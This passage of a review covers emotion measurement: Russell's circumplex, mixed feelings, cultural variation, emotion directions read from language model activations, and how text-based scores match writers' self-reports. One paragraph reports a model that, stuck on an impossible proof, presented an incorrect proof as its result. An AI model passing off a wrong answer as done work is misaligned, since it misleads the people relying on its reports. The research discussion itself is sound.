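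The similarity ratings formed a circle, while the mood ratings formed an ellipse that was longer on the valence axis than on the arousal axis. Valence accounted for 53% to 61% of the variation that the mood words shared, and arousal for 22% to 28%.

This flattening matters most for anxiety and depression. Both are unpleasant, and arousal is what separates them on the map: "nervous" is high and "sad" is low. Shrinking the arousal axis therefore pushes them together. In a circumplex, the correlation between two words should equal the cosine of the angle between them if there is no measurement error, so Feldman could calculate the effect:

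| Data | Angle between "sad" and "nervous" | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of words, 10 students | 62° | 0.47 |
| Current mood, 72 students | 42° | 0.74 |
| Current mood, 120 students | 18° | 0.95 |
| Current mood, 312 students | 15° | 0.97 |

The implied correlations are higher than the actual overlap between anxious and depressed mood because they include only valence and arousal. When Feldman compared full questionnaires for the two, the correlations were between 0.43 and 0.74, which is still high for states that most psychologists consider distinct.

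Feldman's explanation is that people pay less attention to arousal when they report a mood. Someone who feels bad may choose "upset", "unhappy" and "tense" without considering how much energy each word implies. But the mood data would look the same if nervousness and sadness tended to occur together, as they may in a student who is failing a course. Russell noted in 1980 that correlations between self-reports depend on how often states occur together as well as on what the words mean. Feldman acknowledged that correlations could not show how people arrived at their answers.

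The word ratings came from only ten students, a small sample. Feldman cited methodological guidance that ten people are enough to map 16 words in two dimensions, but the misfit of the resulting map was 0.18, above the commonly recommended limit of 0.10. Russell's larger groups also produced a circle from words and a flatter shape from self-reports, so the general result doesn't depend on these ten students. However, the exact amount of flattening depends on them, because the 62 degrees in the table came from their ratings.

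The participants were students, not patients, but Feldman noted that clinicians' ratings of anxious and depressed patients usually overlap in the same way, except in some studies where the clinicians were making a diagnosis and had reason to look for the difference. An app that offers breathing exercises to users with low valence and high arousal, and suggests a walk to users with low valence and low arousal, would be choosing between them by arousal, the dimension that people's mood reports distinguish less well. A user who types "I'm nervous" may mean little more than "I feel bad", but a word lookup will still record high arousal.

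### Different emotions at nearly the same point

Published coordinates show how little can separate emotions that call for different responses. Chamberland, Perichon and Tremblay (2026), in *Emotional responses to art in situ and on screen*, list reference coordinates for a set of emotion words, and Nandy, Nandy and Walters (2023), in *Relationship Between Valence and Arousal for Subjective Experience in a Real-life Setting*, give a matching entry for "worried". All are on a scale from −1 to 1:

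| Word | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | −0.40 | 0.79 |
| Afraid | −0.12 | 0.79 |
| Worried | −0.07 | −0.32 |
| Sad | −0.81 | −0.40 |
| Depressed | −0.81 | −0.48 |

Anger and fear have identical arousal and differ by 0.28 in valence. Sadness and depression are 0.08 apart. Fear is much farther from worry, which most people would consider related to it, than from anger. A chatbot that chose its reply by the nearest word could easily answer a user who is afraid of their partner as though the user were angry with the partner.

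Whether gaps of this size are usable depends on how closely people's ratings match the reference points. Chamberland and colleagues tested this with 104 people, who looked at 17 artworks either in a museum in Quebec or on a screen in a laboratory. After each one, they chose one of 12 emotions, "neutral" or "other", and then rated their valence and arousal. The researchers compared the average ratings for each emotion with the reference coordinates. The order of the emotions matched well, with rank correlations for valence of 0.95 in the museum and 0.88 in the laboratory, and for arousal of 0.78 and 0.88.

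The distances matched less well. The typical distance between an emotion's average and its reference point was 0.52, nearly twice the gap between anger and fear and more than six times the gap between sadness and depression. Random pairing would have given about 1.01, so the map did contain information. Part of the error arose because participants' ratings bunched towards the middle of the scale, which a developer could correct for. But a single user's rating is noisier than these averages, which combined many responses. The participants also named their emotion before they rated it, so some may have rated the word instead of the feeling.

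### Can someone be happy and sad at once?

A valence scale from unpleasant to pleasant has no separate position for a feeling that is both. Suppose a user looking through a dead parent's photographs feels strong affection and strong grief. On separate scales from 0 to 5, they might rate the feeling 4 for pleasantness and 4 for unpleasantness. A user who feels very little might rate both at 0. If a single valence score is the pleasantness rating minus the unpleasantness rating, both users get 0.

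People seem to answer a single valence scale roughly by subtracting unpleasantness from pleasantness. In *Does it matter how you ask?*, participants rated pictures of everyday scenes on a single valence scale and on separate scales for pleasantness and unpleasantness. Pleasantness minus unpleasantness explained 99% of the variation in average valence ratings. The sum of the two explained 65% of the variation in average arousal ratings, so arousal can sometimes reveal mixed feelings that a single valence rating hides. *How are you feeling?* (Kron and colleagues, 2013) found an even closer link between the sum and arousal, and suggested that the separation of valence from arousal may be due more to the scales than to emotional experience.

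Russell's circumplex puts happiness and sadness at opposite ends of one dimension, which implies that a person cannot feel both at the same moment. Early questionnaire results seemed to contradict this, because scores for positive and negative feelings often had little to do with each other. Barrett and Russell (1998), in *Independence and Bipolarity in the Structure of Current Affect*, showed how this could happen even if valence has two opposite ends. A widely used questionnaire, the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, measures positive feeling mostly with energetic words and negative feeling mostly with agitated ones. If P is pleasantness and A is activation, the positive scale measures roughly A + P and the negative scale A − P. Their covariance is

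covariance(A + P, A − P) = variance(A) − variance(P)

When A and P have the same variance, the two scales are uncorrelated, even though pleasant and unpleasant are defined as exact opposites.

Barrett and Russell therefore chose words that were true opposites and covered the whole range of activation. They also measured each feeling in several answer formats so that they could estimate and remove measurement error. In their first study, of 129 people, the estimated correlation between pleasant and unpleasant feeling was −0.92, close to a perfect opposition. Correcting for error made a large difference in an earlier study they cite, by Green, Goldman and Salovey, where the correlation between happiness and sadness scores was −0.25 before correction and an estimated −0.84 after.

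A strong correlation across ordinary moments doesn't rule out exceptions. John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson proposed a rival account, the evaluative space model, in which separate processes produce positive and negative feeling. The processes usually work against each other but can be active together. Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo (2001) tested the model in *Can People Feel Happy and Sad at the Same Time?* by studying people in bittersweet situations.

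They took care over the wording of the questions. Russell and a colleague, James Carroll, had found that people treat the bottom of a scale from "not happy" to "happy" as meaning sad, which confuses the results. Larsen and colleagues therefore used Russell and Carroll's stricter format, which asks "Do you feel happy?" and requests a rating only from people who say yes. Separate questions covered sadness and other feelings. They put these questions to different groups of people on ordinary and on bittersweet occasions:

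| Ordinary occasion | Both happy and sad | Bittersweet occasion | Both happy and sad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving to see *Life Is Beautiful*, a comic and tragic film about a father and son in a concentration camp | 10% | Leaving the film | 44% |
| A typical day in November | 16% | Moving out of a student dormitory | 54% |
| A typical day in July | 20% | Graduation day | 50% |

People on bittersweet occasions did not report more of other opposite pairs, such as calm and tense, as they should have if they were just saying yes to everything or answering carelessly. High arousal would not have identified the mixed feelings after the film either, since people leaving the cinema were less excited than people arriving and not significantly more tense or stressed.

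People who reported both feelings may have switched quickly between them. Larsen and McGraw tested this possibility in *Further evidence for mixed emotions* (2011). In other experiments, people pressed one button while they felt happy and another while they felt sad. They pressed both together for longer during bittersweet film scenes than during other scenes. Switching alone doesn't easily explain this result, though the button presses still depend on people's judgement of what they feel.

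Russell has argued that mixed emotions of this kind are compatible with a single valence dimension, because an emotion such as bittersweet pride is more complex than core affect. A graduate could be glad about the degree and sad about leaving friends but feel mildly good overall. Larsen and Hershfield (2021) still describe the two models as making conflicting predictions about happiness and sadness, but a developer doesn't need to settle the disagreement. Most people on ordinary days reported one feeling or the other, so a single scale will often be adequate for them. It is less suitable for people going through bereavement, separation or leaving home, which are also common reasons to look for support. Under either theory, asking one question about pleasant feelings and another about unpleasant ones would distinguish a grieving user from an indifferent one.

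### How many dimensions?

Separate scales for pleasant and unpleasant feelings still wouldn't distinguish anger from fear. Some researchers have concluded that the map needs more dimensions.

Fontaine and colleagues (2007), in *The World of Emotions is not Two-Dimensional*, studied emotion words in three languages. They described each word using 144 features covering how a person appraises an event, what happens in the body, how the emotion shows, what the person wants to do, how the emotion feels, and how the person tries to control it. They needed four dimensions to capture the similarities and differences between the words. In order of importance, these were pleasantness, control, arousal and unpredictability. Many developers keep arousal in their affect scores but drop dominance, the closest equivalent to control, even though control ranked above arousal in this study.

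The choice of features helps explain why Fontaine and colleagues found four dimensions, more than Russell did. Russell's students judged only which feelings were similar, and a third dimension barely improved the map. Fontaine and colleagues included urges to act and judgements about events, where control and unpredictability have an obvious role. Like Russell's word tasks, their study concerned what emotion words mean, so it can't show how many dimensions people's feelings have from one hour to the next.

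In *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients* (2017), Cowen and Keltner collected people's reports of the emotions that 2,185 short videos produced in them. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, which reused the data, reports that 853 people took part and that between 9 and 17 of them said yes or no to each of 34 emotion categories for each video. Others rated the videos on 14 scales. Cowen and Keltner found 27 distinct kinds of emotional response, which blended into one another instead of forming separate clusters.

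This describes emotion in much more detail than a circle with two axes, and it is based on reactions to videos people had just watched. But it is a limited guide to what an app should measure. The analysis averaged across viewers, so it describes how videos differ, not how one person's feelings change over a week. A short clip is also unlikely to make viewers feel guilty about their own conduct or hopeless for a month. The number 27 depends partly on which videos were shown and on the 34 categories people could choose from.

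The art study is a smaller example of a standard list missing some feelings. Participants most often chose "fascination", which Chamberland and colleagues had added because it is important in responses to art. Their reference table has no entry for it, so they gave it the coordinates of "excited". In another 106 of 1,767 responses, participants chose "other", even though 12 emotions and "neutral" were available.

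Chamberland and colleagues point out that Russell later limited the circumplex model to core affect. This is a good defence of the theory, but it doesn't help an app that uses core affect alone to decide whether a user is frightened, angry or bereaved.

### Differences between people and cultures

The relationship between valence and arousal can also vary from person to person. In many studies, arousal is lowest for neutral feelings and rises as feelings become more pleasant or more unpleasant, forming a V on a graph. If everyone's feelings followed the same V, a developer could predict much about arousal from valence.

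Kuppens, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, in *The Relation Between Valence and Arousal in Subjective Experience* (2013), found that a century of research had produced six proposals about how valence and arousal are related, but no conclusive evidence for any of them. They then compared the proposals using eight data sets, which included reactions to pictures and paintings, memories of emotional events, and reports from daily life. According to a summary by Nandy and colleagues, a lopsided V-shaped relationship fitted the group data best in seven of the eight data sets, but it predicted arousal poorly. Individuals varied so much that the relationship could take almost any form, or none. For example, one user may become agitated as their mood worsens, while another slows down.

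In *The Relation Between Valence and Arousal in Subjective Experience Varies With Personality and Culture* (2017), the same group looked for the sources of this variation and found that it was associated with personality and culture. In a much larger comparison, *On the relationship between valence and arousal in samples across the globe* (2023), Yik and colleagues asked 8,590 people in 33 societies, speaking 25 languages, to remember a moment and report how they had felt. Across all the samples together, arousal rose as feelings became more pleasant but not as they became more unpleasant. The results supported neither a symmetric V nor the independence of valence and arousal. Valence accounted for 5% of the variation in arousal in Finland and 43% in Beijing.

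In these reports, people were not reliably highly aroused during very unpleasant moments, so there is little support for a system that has learned to predict agitation in distressed users. Its predictions could also be wrong in one country if it learned them from data in another.

Picture ratings suggest that people in different countries agree more about valence than about arousal. In *A new type of pictorial database*, Americans and Chinese people rated 583 images. Their average valence ratings correlated at 0.936, but their arousal ratings correlated at only 0.282. The Americans rated both very pleasant and very unpleasant images as arousing, which gives a V-shaped pattern, while the Chinese arousal ratings changed linearly with valence. *Validation of the open biological negative image set for a Portuguese population* reports that the V shape was less evident in Japan than in Portugal,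 but *Nencki Affective Picture System* reports it for both Iranians and Europeans. Some of these differences could come from translation or from how people understand "arousal", rather than from differences in feeling.

Nandy and colleagues studied people closer to the likely users of a mental-health app. Their 155 participants lived in supportive housing in Fort Worth, Texas, after long periods of homelessness, and all had reported a mental-health condition. Each morning, a phone app asked them how strongly they agreed that they felt happy, frustrated, sad, worried, restless, excited, calm, bored and sluggish. They completed 18,357 of these assessments over a year. Arousal rose with valence in a straight line rather than in a V. For each one-point increase in valence, arousal rose by an average of 0.25 for participants of colour and 0.19 for white participants.

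The way the researchers calculated the scores could explain this more simply than a universal structure of affect, which they suggested as a possibility. They multiplied each of the nine answers by that word's reference coordinates and added up the results, without asking participants about valence or arousal. Every answer therefore counted towards both scores. Each extra point for "excited" adds 0.70 to valence and 0.71 to arousal, and each extra point for "bored" lowers both. Higher ratings for "calm" and "frustrated" move the two scores in opposite directions, but not enough to cancel this out.

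The size of the effect follows from the coordinates. If a participant's nine answers varied by the same amount and had no relationship to one another, the expected slope would be

slope = sum of (valence × arousal) over the nine words ÷ sum of (valence²) over the nine words

This is 0.596 ÷ 3.084, or about 0.19, the same as the slope for white participants. A slope of about this size could therefore appear even if the participants' valence and arousal were unrelated. The calculation doesn't prove that the observed relationship is an artefact, because real answers are related to one another. A developer who computes both scores from the same words, as the lexicon methods do, can create a similar pattern in a user's mood chart.

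## What language models' internal representations of emotion show

Russell's students arranged emotion words in a circle, and several research teams have since found a similar arrangement in language models by reading their activations directly instead of asking them for ratings. So far, the evidence supports the conclusion that models have learned how people write about emotion. It does not establish that these readings measure the user's emotions, which would let an app detect feelings that the user never put into words.

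### From emotional text to a direction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The list is usually several thousand numbers long. To find the direction for sadness, researchers run many sad texts through the model, average the activations, and subtract the average for a baseline set of texts. The subtraction removes whatever the two sets share, such as being in English.

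Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, use neutral texts as the baseline:

v_e = (1 ÷ |D_e|) × Σ h(x) over texts in D_e − (1 ÷ |D_neutral|) × Σ h(x) over texts in D_neutral

Here v_e is the direction for emotion e, h(x) is the list of activations at the last token of text x, D_e is the set of texts labelled with that emotion, and |D_e| is the number of those texts. The texts were Reddit comments from GoEmotions that had exactly one label. The team repeated the calculation at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and of two Qwen models from Alibaba.

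Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for sad texts and (1, 2) for neutral ones. The sadness direction would be the difference, (2, −1). One way to get a reading for a new message is to subtract the neutral average from its activations, multiply each resulting number by the matching number in the direction, add the products and divide by the direction's length, √5. A message at (4, 1) then gets a reading of 3.1, and one at (1, 3) gets −0.4.

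*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) used stories instead of comments. The researchers work at the AI company Anthropic and studied its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words, or 205,200 in all. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the model's activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, because the emotion should be clear by then, and subtracted the average for all 171 emotions. They also removed the main patterns of variation found in unemotional transcripts.

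What a reading means depends on the baseline, so developers can't treat readings from different baselines as interchangeable. With a neutral baseline, the direction for fear includes whatever emotional texts have in common. With the average of all emotions as the baseline, that shared part cancels out, and the direction shows how fear differs from other emotions.

### Extracting valence and arousal

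Principal component analysis finds the axis, or component, along which a set of emotion directions differ most, then the axis at right angles to it along which they differ most, and so on. The analysis uses no information about valence or arousal, so researchers check afterwards whether the emotions' positions along each component match ratings of how pleasant or activated those emotions are.

In Llama, the first component matched valence well, with a correlation of 0.89 at the best layer. No single component matched arousal better than 0.54. Sun and colleagues therefore used ridge regression to find the combination of components that best predicts each rating:

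β_V = the weights β that minimise ‖Zβ − y_V‖² + λ‖β‖²

w_V = U_k β_V, rescaled to a length of 1

valence reading = (h − μ) · w_V

Z holds each emotion's position on the top k components, and y_V holds its valence rating minus the average rating. The first term in the top line is the squared error of the predictions. The second term penalises large weights, which makes the regression less likely to fit chance patterns in a small set of emotions. U_k contains the components, so w_V is the valence axis in the model's activations. The last line gives the valence reading for a text with activations h, where μ is the average activation. The calculation for arousal is the same. Sun and colleagues then set the two axes at right angles, so valence and arousal are separate in their space partly because of this adjustment.

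Sun and colleagues got the ratings by asking the models to rate the names of 27 emotions. In Llama, the valence axis correlated with these ratings at 0.97 and the arousal axis at 0.87. With human ratings from the NRC-VAD lexicon instead, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.95. However, the regression had already used the ratings of the same 27 labels, so a good fit was partly guaranteed.

In a harder test, Sun and colleagues compared the model's readings for 44,728 words from the lexicon with the human ratings. The correlations were 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal, each at its best layer. Squaring these correlations shows that the readings accounted for about half of the variation in valence ratings but only 5% in arousal ratings. Sun and colleagues explain that arousal depends on the situation, which a single word doesn't describe. Readings for whole messages might therefore do better,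 but this test covered only single words.

The evidence for a circle is also stronger in Llama than in the two Qwen models. Sun and colleagues fitted a circle to the emotions' positions and divided their average distance from its centre by the standard deviation of those distances. A higher ratio means the points follow a circle more closely. Llama scored 4.08, and the Qwen models scored 3.13 and 2.76. Points scattered evenly over a filled disc would score about 2.8, so only Llama's emotions clearly form a ring.

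### How much lies outside the plane

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first two components accounted for 26% and 15% of the variation among the 171 directions. Sofroniew and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 45 of the same emotion words from a 1977 study by Russell and Mehrabian. The first component correlated with valence ratings at 0.81, and the second with arousal ratings at 0.66.

The valence and arousal components together account for 41% of the variation among the directions. Some of the remaining 59% separates emotions with similar valence and arousal. For example, when Sofroniew and colleagues grouped the directions into ten clusters, anger and hostility fell into one cluster and fear into another. Some of the remaining variation may have nothing to do with emotion, because the directions can also reflect details of the stories' settings.

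In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) also found more than two dimensions. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, to distinguish pairs of emotions, and treated pairs that were harder to distinguish as closer together. By one estimate, about 17 dimensions were needed to describe the distances among 20 emotions. Their method probably inflates this number because the classifiers were right more than 90% of the time on average. Most emotions were therefore about equally far apart, and 20 equally distant points cannot fit in two dimensions.

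A developer who can read a model's activations has little reason to keep only valence and arousal, because that would discard much of the information that could help distinguish a frightened message from an angry one.

### Replications in open models

Anthropic did not release its stories or code, so other researchers have had to rebuild the method. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, followed it most closely, generating a new set of 205,200 stories and running them through Gemma 2 27B. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested two smaller models with two sets of stories, one written by each model. The table gives the correlation of the first component with human valence ratings and of the second with human arousal ratings:

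| Model | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Sofroniew and colleagues) | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B (Hollowell) | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B, best layers (van der Ben and colleagues) | 0.76 | 0.17 or 0.45, depending on the stories |
| Gemma 4 E4B, best layers (van der Ben and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.21 or 0.41, depending on the stories |

Valence appears in every model, but only at some layers. In Apertus-8B, the correlation was near zero through the first half of the layers. In Gemma 4 E4B, it peaked before the middle and then fell sharply. A developer who copied the layer setting from one model to the other could get an almost meaningless valence score.

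Arousal is less dependable, as it was in Feldman's mood reports. Hollowell obtained nearly the same arousal correlation as Anthropic but does not count it as a successful replication. The correlation appeared only in the later layers and with the full set of emotions. When Hollowell repeated the analysis on random sets of 27 emotions, the number Sun and colleagues used, the typical correlation fell to 0.43. The smaller number of emotions probably explains why Sun and colleagues found no single component for arousal. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that one of their story sets contained more cues to arousal.

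The method may not work in very small models. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) found that subtracting the average of all emotions did not produce a space organised by valence in such models. Jeong also reported a large difference between extracting directions from text the model writes and extracting them from text it reads. A follow-up, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), traced part of that difference to the numerical precision at which the models ran, a technical setting unrelated to emotion.

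*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied Gemma and Llama models using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into thousands of features that are easier to interpret. Maps built from these features followed valence and arousal in both English and Chinese, and the features predicted people's ratings of words. However, the program that drew the maps had access to the words' emotion labels, so the grouping did not come entirely from the models.

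### A map learned from words

Much of this geometry is already present in the model's embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token before the first layer, and it is the same in every sentence. Hollowell averaged the embeddings of the words in each story and repeated the analysis. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" were already almost identical, and the first component correlated with human valence ratings at 0.48. The correlation for arousal, however, was only 0.18 in the embeddings and rose to 0.67 about two-thirds of the way through the model.

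Sofroniew and colleagues did not find the valence and arousal axes surprising, and they present them as a sanity check on the directions. Stories about sadness use different words from stories about joy, and a model trained to predict text learns which words occur together.

Models that don't hold conversations can produce Russell's circle too. Belaref, Sadok and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Decoding of Russell's Circumplex Model of Affect*, repeated Russell's ordering task with RoBERTa, which processes text, and wav2vec 2.0, which processes speech. They averaged the representations of recordings in each of eight categories of feeling, then searched all 5,040 possible circular orders for the smoothest. A model combining text and speech gave exactly Russell's order. This result was partly built into the test, because the team had assigned recordings to categories using human ratings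 of valence and arousal and had trained the combined model to classify emotions.

These results are good evidence that models have learned from human language how emotion words relate to each other. That knowledge could help a model interpret a user's message. But the agreement between the model's representations and people's ratings is weak evidence that the model is right about how any particular user feels. The model learned from text by people who understand emotion words as the raters do, so its representations would match the ratings even if it often misjudged individual writers.

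### What context adds

Internal readings avoid some of the errors that word averaging makes. Sofroniew and colleagues compared messages in which a user said they were or were not feeling an emotion. In the early layers, the emotion word produced a high reading in both cases, as it would in a word lookup. By the late layers, the reading for the negated version had dropped to nearly zero.

The model also distinguished between different people's emotions. In 16 test passages, two people felt different emotions. When the text later referred back to one of them, the reading for that person's emotion rose again and the other reading stayed low. Averaging misses this distinction in "my sister is excited and I feel empty".

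Anthropic tested 12 messages that implied an emotion without naming it, including one from a user who had been unemployed for 18 months, had no savings left and had just received an eviction notice. The messages generally produced high readings for the intended emotion. Hollowell did not reproduce this result with the same messages on Gemma 2 27B, an open model, where the intended emotion never had the highest reading. Adjusting for each direction's usual level improved the results, but Hollowell chose that adjustment after the first analysis had failed and does not treat the improvement as a finding. Hollowell also took the readings at the end of the user's message, whereas Anthropic took them just before the reply.

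### Readings that follow the situation

Sofroniew and colleagues gave a model two versions of a message that differed only in how much Tylenol the user had taken. The user says "I feel really great right now" and that their pain is gone, then asks for help getting more. The "terrified" reading in the late layers was higher at 8,000 mg, a life-threatening dose, than at 1,000 mg, even though the user expressed the same happiness in both versions. The difference appeared while the model was still processing the user's message and was largest just before the reply.

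This reading is wrong as a measurement of the user's mood, since the user says they feel great and may well mean it. It is still useful as a response to danger, because the user needs urgent medical help however they feel. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret it as the model's assessment of the situation. An app that stored the reading under "user's emotion" would wrongly record that a cheerful user was terrified. Correcting the record to match the user's mood would remove the warning.

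Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that emotion directions in general may reflect how models represent situations. People describe situations in emotional language, so a direction extracted from stories about desperate characters will also respond to having no options left. Peiris's example comes from Anthropic's published tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was given a proof that could not be completed. The "desperate" reading rose as the model's attempts failed, then fell when it settled on a trivial approach. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris thinks a change of situation, from being stuck to having a way forward, explains this sequence better than a series of emotions does.

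Peiris offers this as a hypothesis about the model's own behaviour and proposes experiments to test it. The same doubt applies to readings of users' emotions. A high "desperate" reading for the person facing eviction may mean only that they described a desperate situation. They could feel desperate, numb, or relieved that months of waiting are over.

Readings at single tokens can also be misleading. Hollowell ran the 171 directions over 47,274 documents and found the token with the highest reading for each direction. For 90 directions, that token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". The surrounding passages were usually emotional, so a reading averaged over a passage is safer than one taken at its peak. Sixteen directions for different kinds of fear also picked out many of the same passages. Hollowell compares them to a single detector for a racing heart,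 which can accompany panic, exercise or a heart problem.

### Whose emotion a reading describes

Even a correct reading would mostly measure the tone of the chatbot's next reply, rather than the user's emotions, if an app took it just before that reply. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight user messages that called for a reply in a different emotional tone, such as one from a user who had lost their job without warning after 15 years. They took readings at the end of each message and again just before the reply, and the two sets correlated at only 0.11. The later readings predicted the reply's emotional tone much better than the earlier ones, with a correlation of 0.87 compared with 0.59. Across the eight messages, the "loving" reading also rose before the reply, which suggests that it reflected the caring tone of the reply to come.

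The model has separate sets of directions for the emotion of the current speaker and the emotion of the other speaker. The two sets are almost at right angles, so a program that used the wrong set would detect very little of the emotion it was meant to measure. Neither set is specific to the user or the chatbot, because the current speaker is the user during the user's message and the chatbot during the reply. Sofroniew and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced the two parties with "Person 1" and "Person 2".

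The "other speaker" directions seem to include how the current speaker might react, so they don't measure only the user's emotions either. In another conversation, a user sent a confused message full of misused technical terms. The "afraid" reading rose during the model's reasoning, before its reply, about whether the user might be experiencing disorganised thinking. That reading was closer to concern about the user than to anything the user had expressed.

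A mood tracker needs a record that lasts from one message to the next. Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent record of any speaker's emotional state in emotion vectors, which mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the next few words. If a user mentions a father's death and then asks about parking at the crematorium, the readings on the second message may largely concern parking. Some context does carry over, because in a message about an anniversary party, readings in the late layers still differed slightly depending on whether the couple's relationship had been going well or badly. The model can also use earlier tokens, so it may reply with sympathy even if no current reading shows grief.

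The team then tried to build a probe, a classifier trained on activations, that would detect a speaker's emotion even when the speaker was hiding it or talking about something else. They trained it on generated dialogues with a specified emotion for each character. On dialogues not used in training, it identified a hidden emotion 76% of the time. Random guessing among the 15 emotions would have been right about 7% of the time. When the character discussed a neutral topic without expressing the emotion, the probe identified it 39% of the time.

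The probe failed on natural text. Readings were very low overall, and the passages with the highest readings had little recognisable emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the generated dialogues. A lasting record might still exist in a form that this kind of probe can't detect. But someone who writes "I'm fine, just tired" may be hiding the kind of emotion the probe was built to find, and a developer who had tested the probe only on generated dialogues would have thought it worked.

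### A good map with poor recognition

Choi and Weber found that a model's internal arrangement of emotions can resemble human ratings even when its labels for individual messages often differ from people's. They asked Gemma 2 9B to label Reddit comments with one of the 28 categories from GoEmotions. It agreed with the human annotators on about 19.4% of them, compared with the 3.6% expected from random guessing. They then compared the arrangement of emotions at each layer with people's valence and arousal ratings of 17 emotion words. The match was statistically significant in 36 of the model's 42 layers.

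| Model | Comments labelled correctly | Layers that match human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.4% | 36 of 42 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.7% | 17 of 32 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21.3% | 34 of 80 |

Averaging explains part of this gap. Suppose the activations for joyful and angry comments differ by 1 unit on average, but individual comments of each kind vary with a standard deviation of 5 units. A program that used these activations to classify single comments would be right about 54% of the time. The average of 400 comments would typically be off by only 0.25 units, which is small enough to place joy and anger correctly on a map. An app has to judge one person's message, so it can't average out this variation.

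The maps also had an advantage because Choi and Weber built them only from comments that the model had labelled correctly. A significant match means only that the arrangement fits human ratings better than it would if the emotion names were shuffled. The labelling task, however, was hard, because the models had to choose among 28 overlapping categories without special training. All three models are also older, and newer ones may label comments more accurately.

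The activations did contain some information about when the model was wrong. Activations for mislabelled comments tended to lie closer to the boundary between the model's answer and the annotators' label. Choi and Weber used these distances to predict whether Gemma's label was correct. Their predictions were right 77.6% of the time, compared with 69.4% for always predicting the more common outcome. An app could use such predictions to decide when to ask the user a question instead of acting on a doubtful label.

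### Present, used and useful

Researchers can sometimes extract information from activations that the model itself doesn't use. One way to check whether the model uses it is steering, which means adding a direction to the activations and seeing how the output changes. Sun and colleagues added the valence axis while Llama answered 130 emotionally neutral prompts. At full strength, this raised the valence of its answers by 0.75 on a scale from 1 to 5, and subtracting the axis lowered it by 0.73. Steering arousal had a less even effect, with a rise of 0.50 in one direction and a fall of 0.16 in the other. Steering is good evidence that these directions influence the tone of what a model writes, but not evidence about the person it is writing to.

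In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) tested whether emotion directions affect how two small Qwen models judge text. A simple classifier using readings on eight emotion directions could tell positive tweets from negative ones with 89% accuracy in one model and 91% in the other. The team then removed the emotion directions from the activations and asked the models to judge the tweets. Accuracy fell by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than after random changes of the same size. On sentences from film reviews, the extra loss was even smaller and not statistically significant.

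They also tested whether the readings were useful in practice. On 20,000 Amazon reviews, classifiers that used emotion readings were more accurate than the models' own answers, but they did not consistently beat a simpler correction based only on how much more likely the model was to answer "positive" than "negative". For this task, reading the model's activations had little advantage over working with its answers. Judging whether a review is positive is much easier than judging how a user feels, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit in harder cases.

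In these studies, as in EmoBank, people other than the writer or speaker rated valence and arousal. Researchers could run a more direct test on the posts that Bagdon and colleagues collected. They could take readings at the end of each post and check whether these matched the writer's feelings more closely than a human reader's guess did.

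## How well inference from text matches what writers say they felt

App users write the text being scored, so the most relevant test of an affect score is whether it matches what they say they felt. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested this on social media posts, customer-service chats, diaries and conversations with a companion app. In the two that report correlations with self-rated emotion, the correlation is moderate for valence and weaker for arousal. There is less evidence that scores track changes in one person's mood.

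### What authors said about their own posts

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 people in the United States. Each writer ticked every emotion they thought their post expressed, choosing from the 27 GoEmotions categories plus neutral. Six other people then judged each post from the same screenshot. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models also labelled every post, and the researchers took a majority vote within each group.

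Simple percentage agreement would make all the annotators look good, because most emotions are absent from most posts. If authors mark sadness in 10 posts out of 100, an annotator who never marks it agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The annotator who never marks sadness gets a kappa of 0. Suppose another annotator marks 10 posts as sad, and 4 of them are among the 10 the authors marked. The annotator and the authors agree on those 4 posts and on 84 that neither marked, or 88% of the posts. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.06 ÷ 0.18, or 0.33.

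F1 leaves out the posts that neither side marked. It combines precision, the share of the annotator's "sad" labels that are right, with recall, the share of the authors' sad posts that the annotator finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision and recall are both 4 out of 10 in this example, so F1 is 0.40. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all the emotions, so a rare emotion such as grief counts as much as joy.

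In the study, kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. The other results were:

| | Precision | Recall | Macro F1, 28 categories | Macro F1, 7 broad groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Annotators similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Annotators unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

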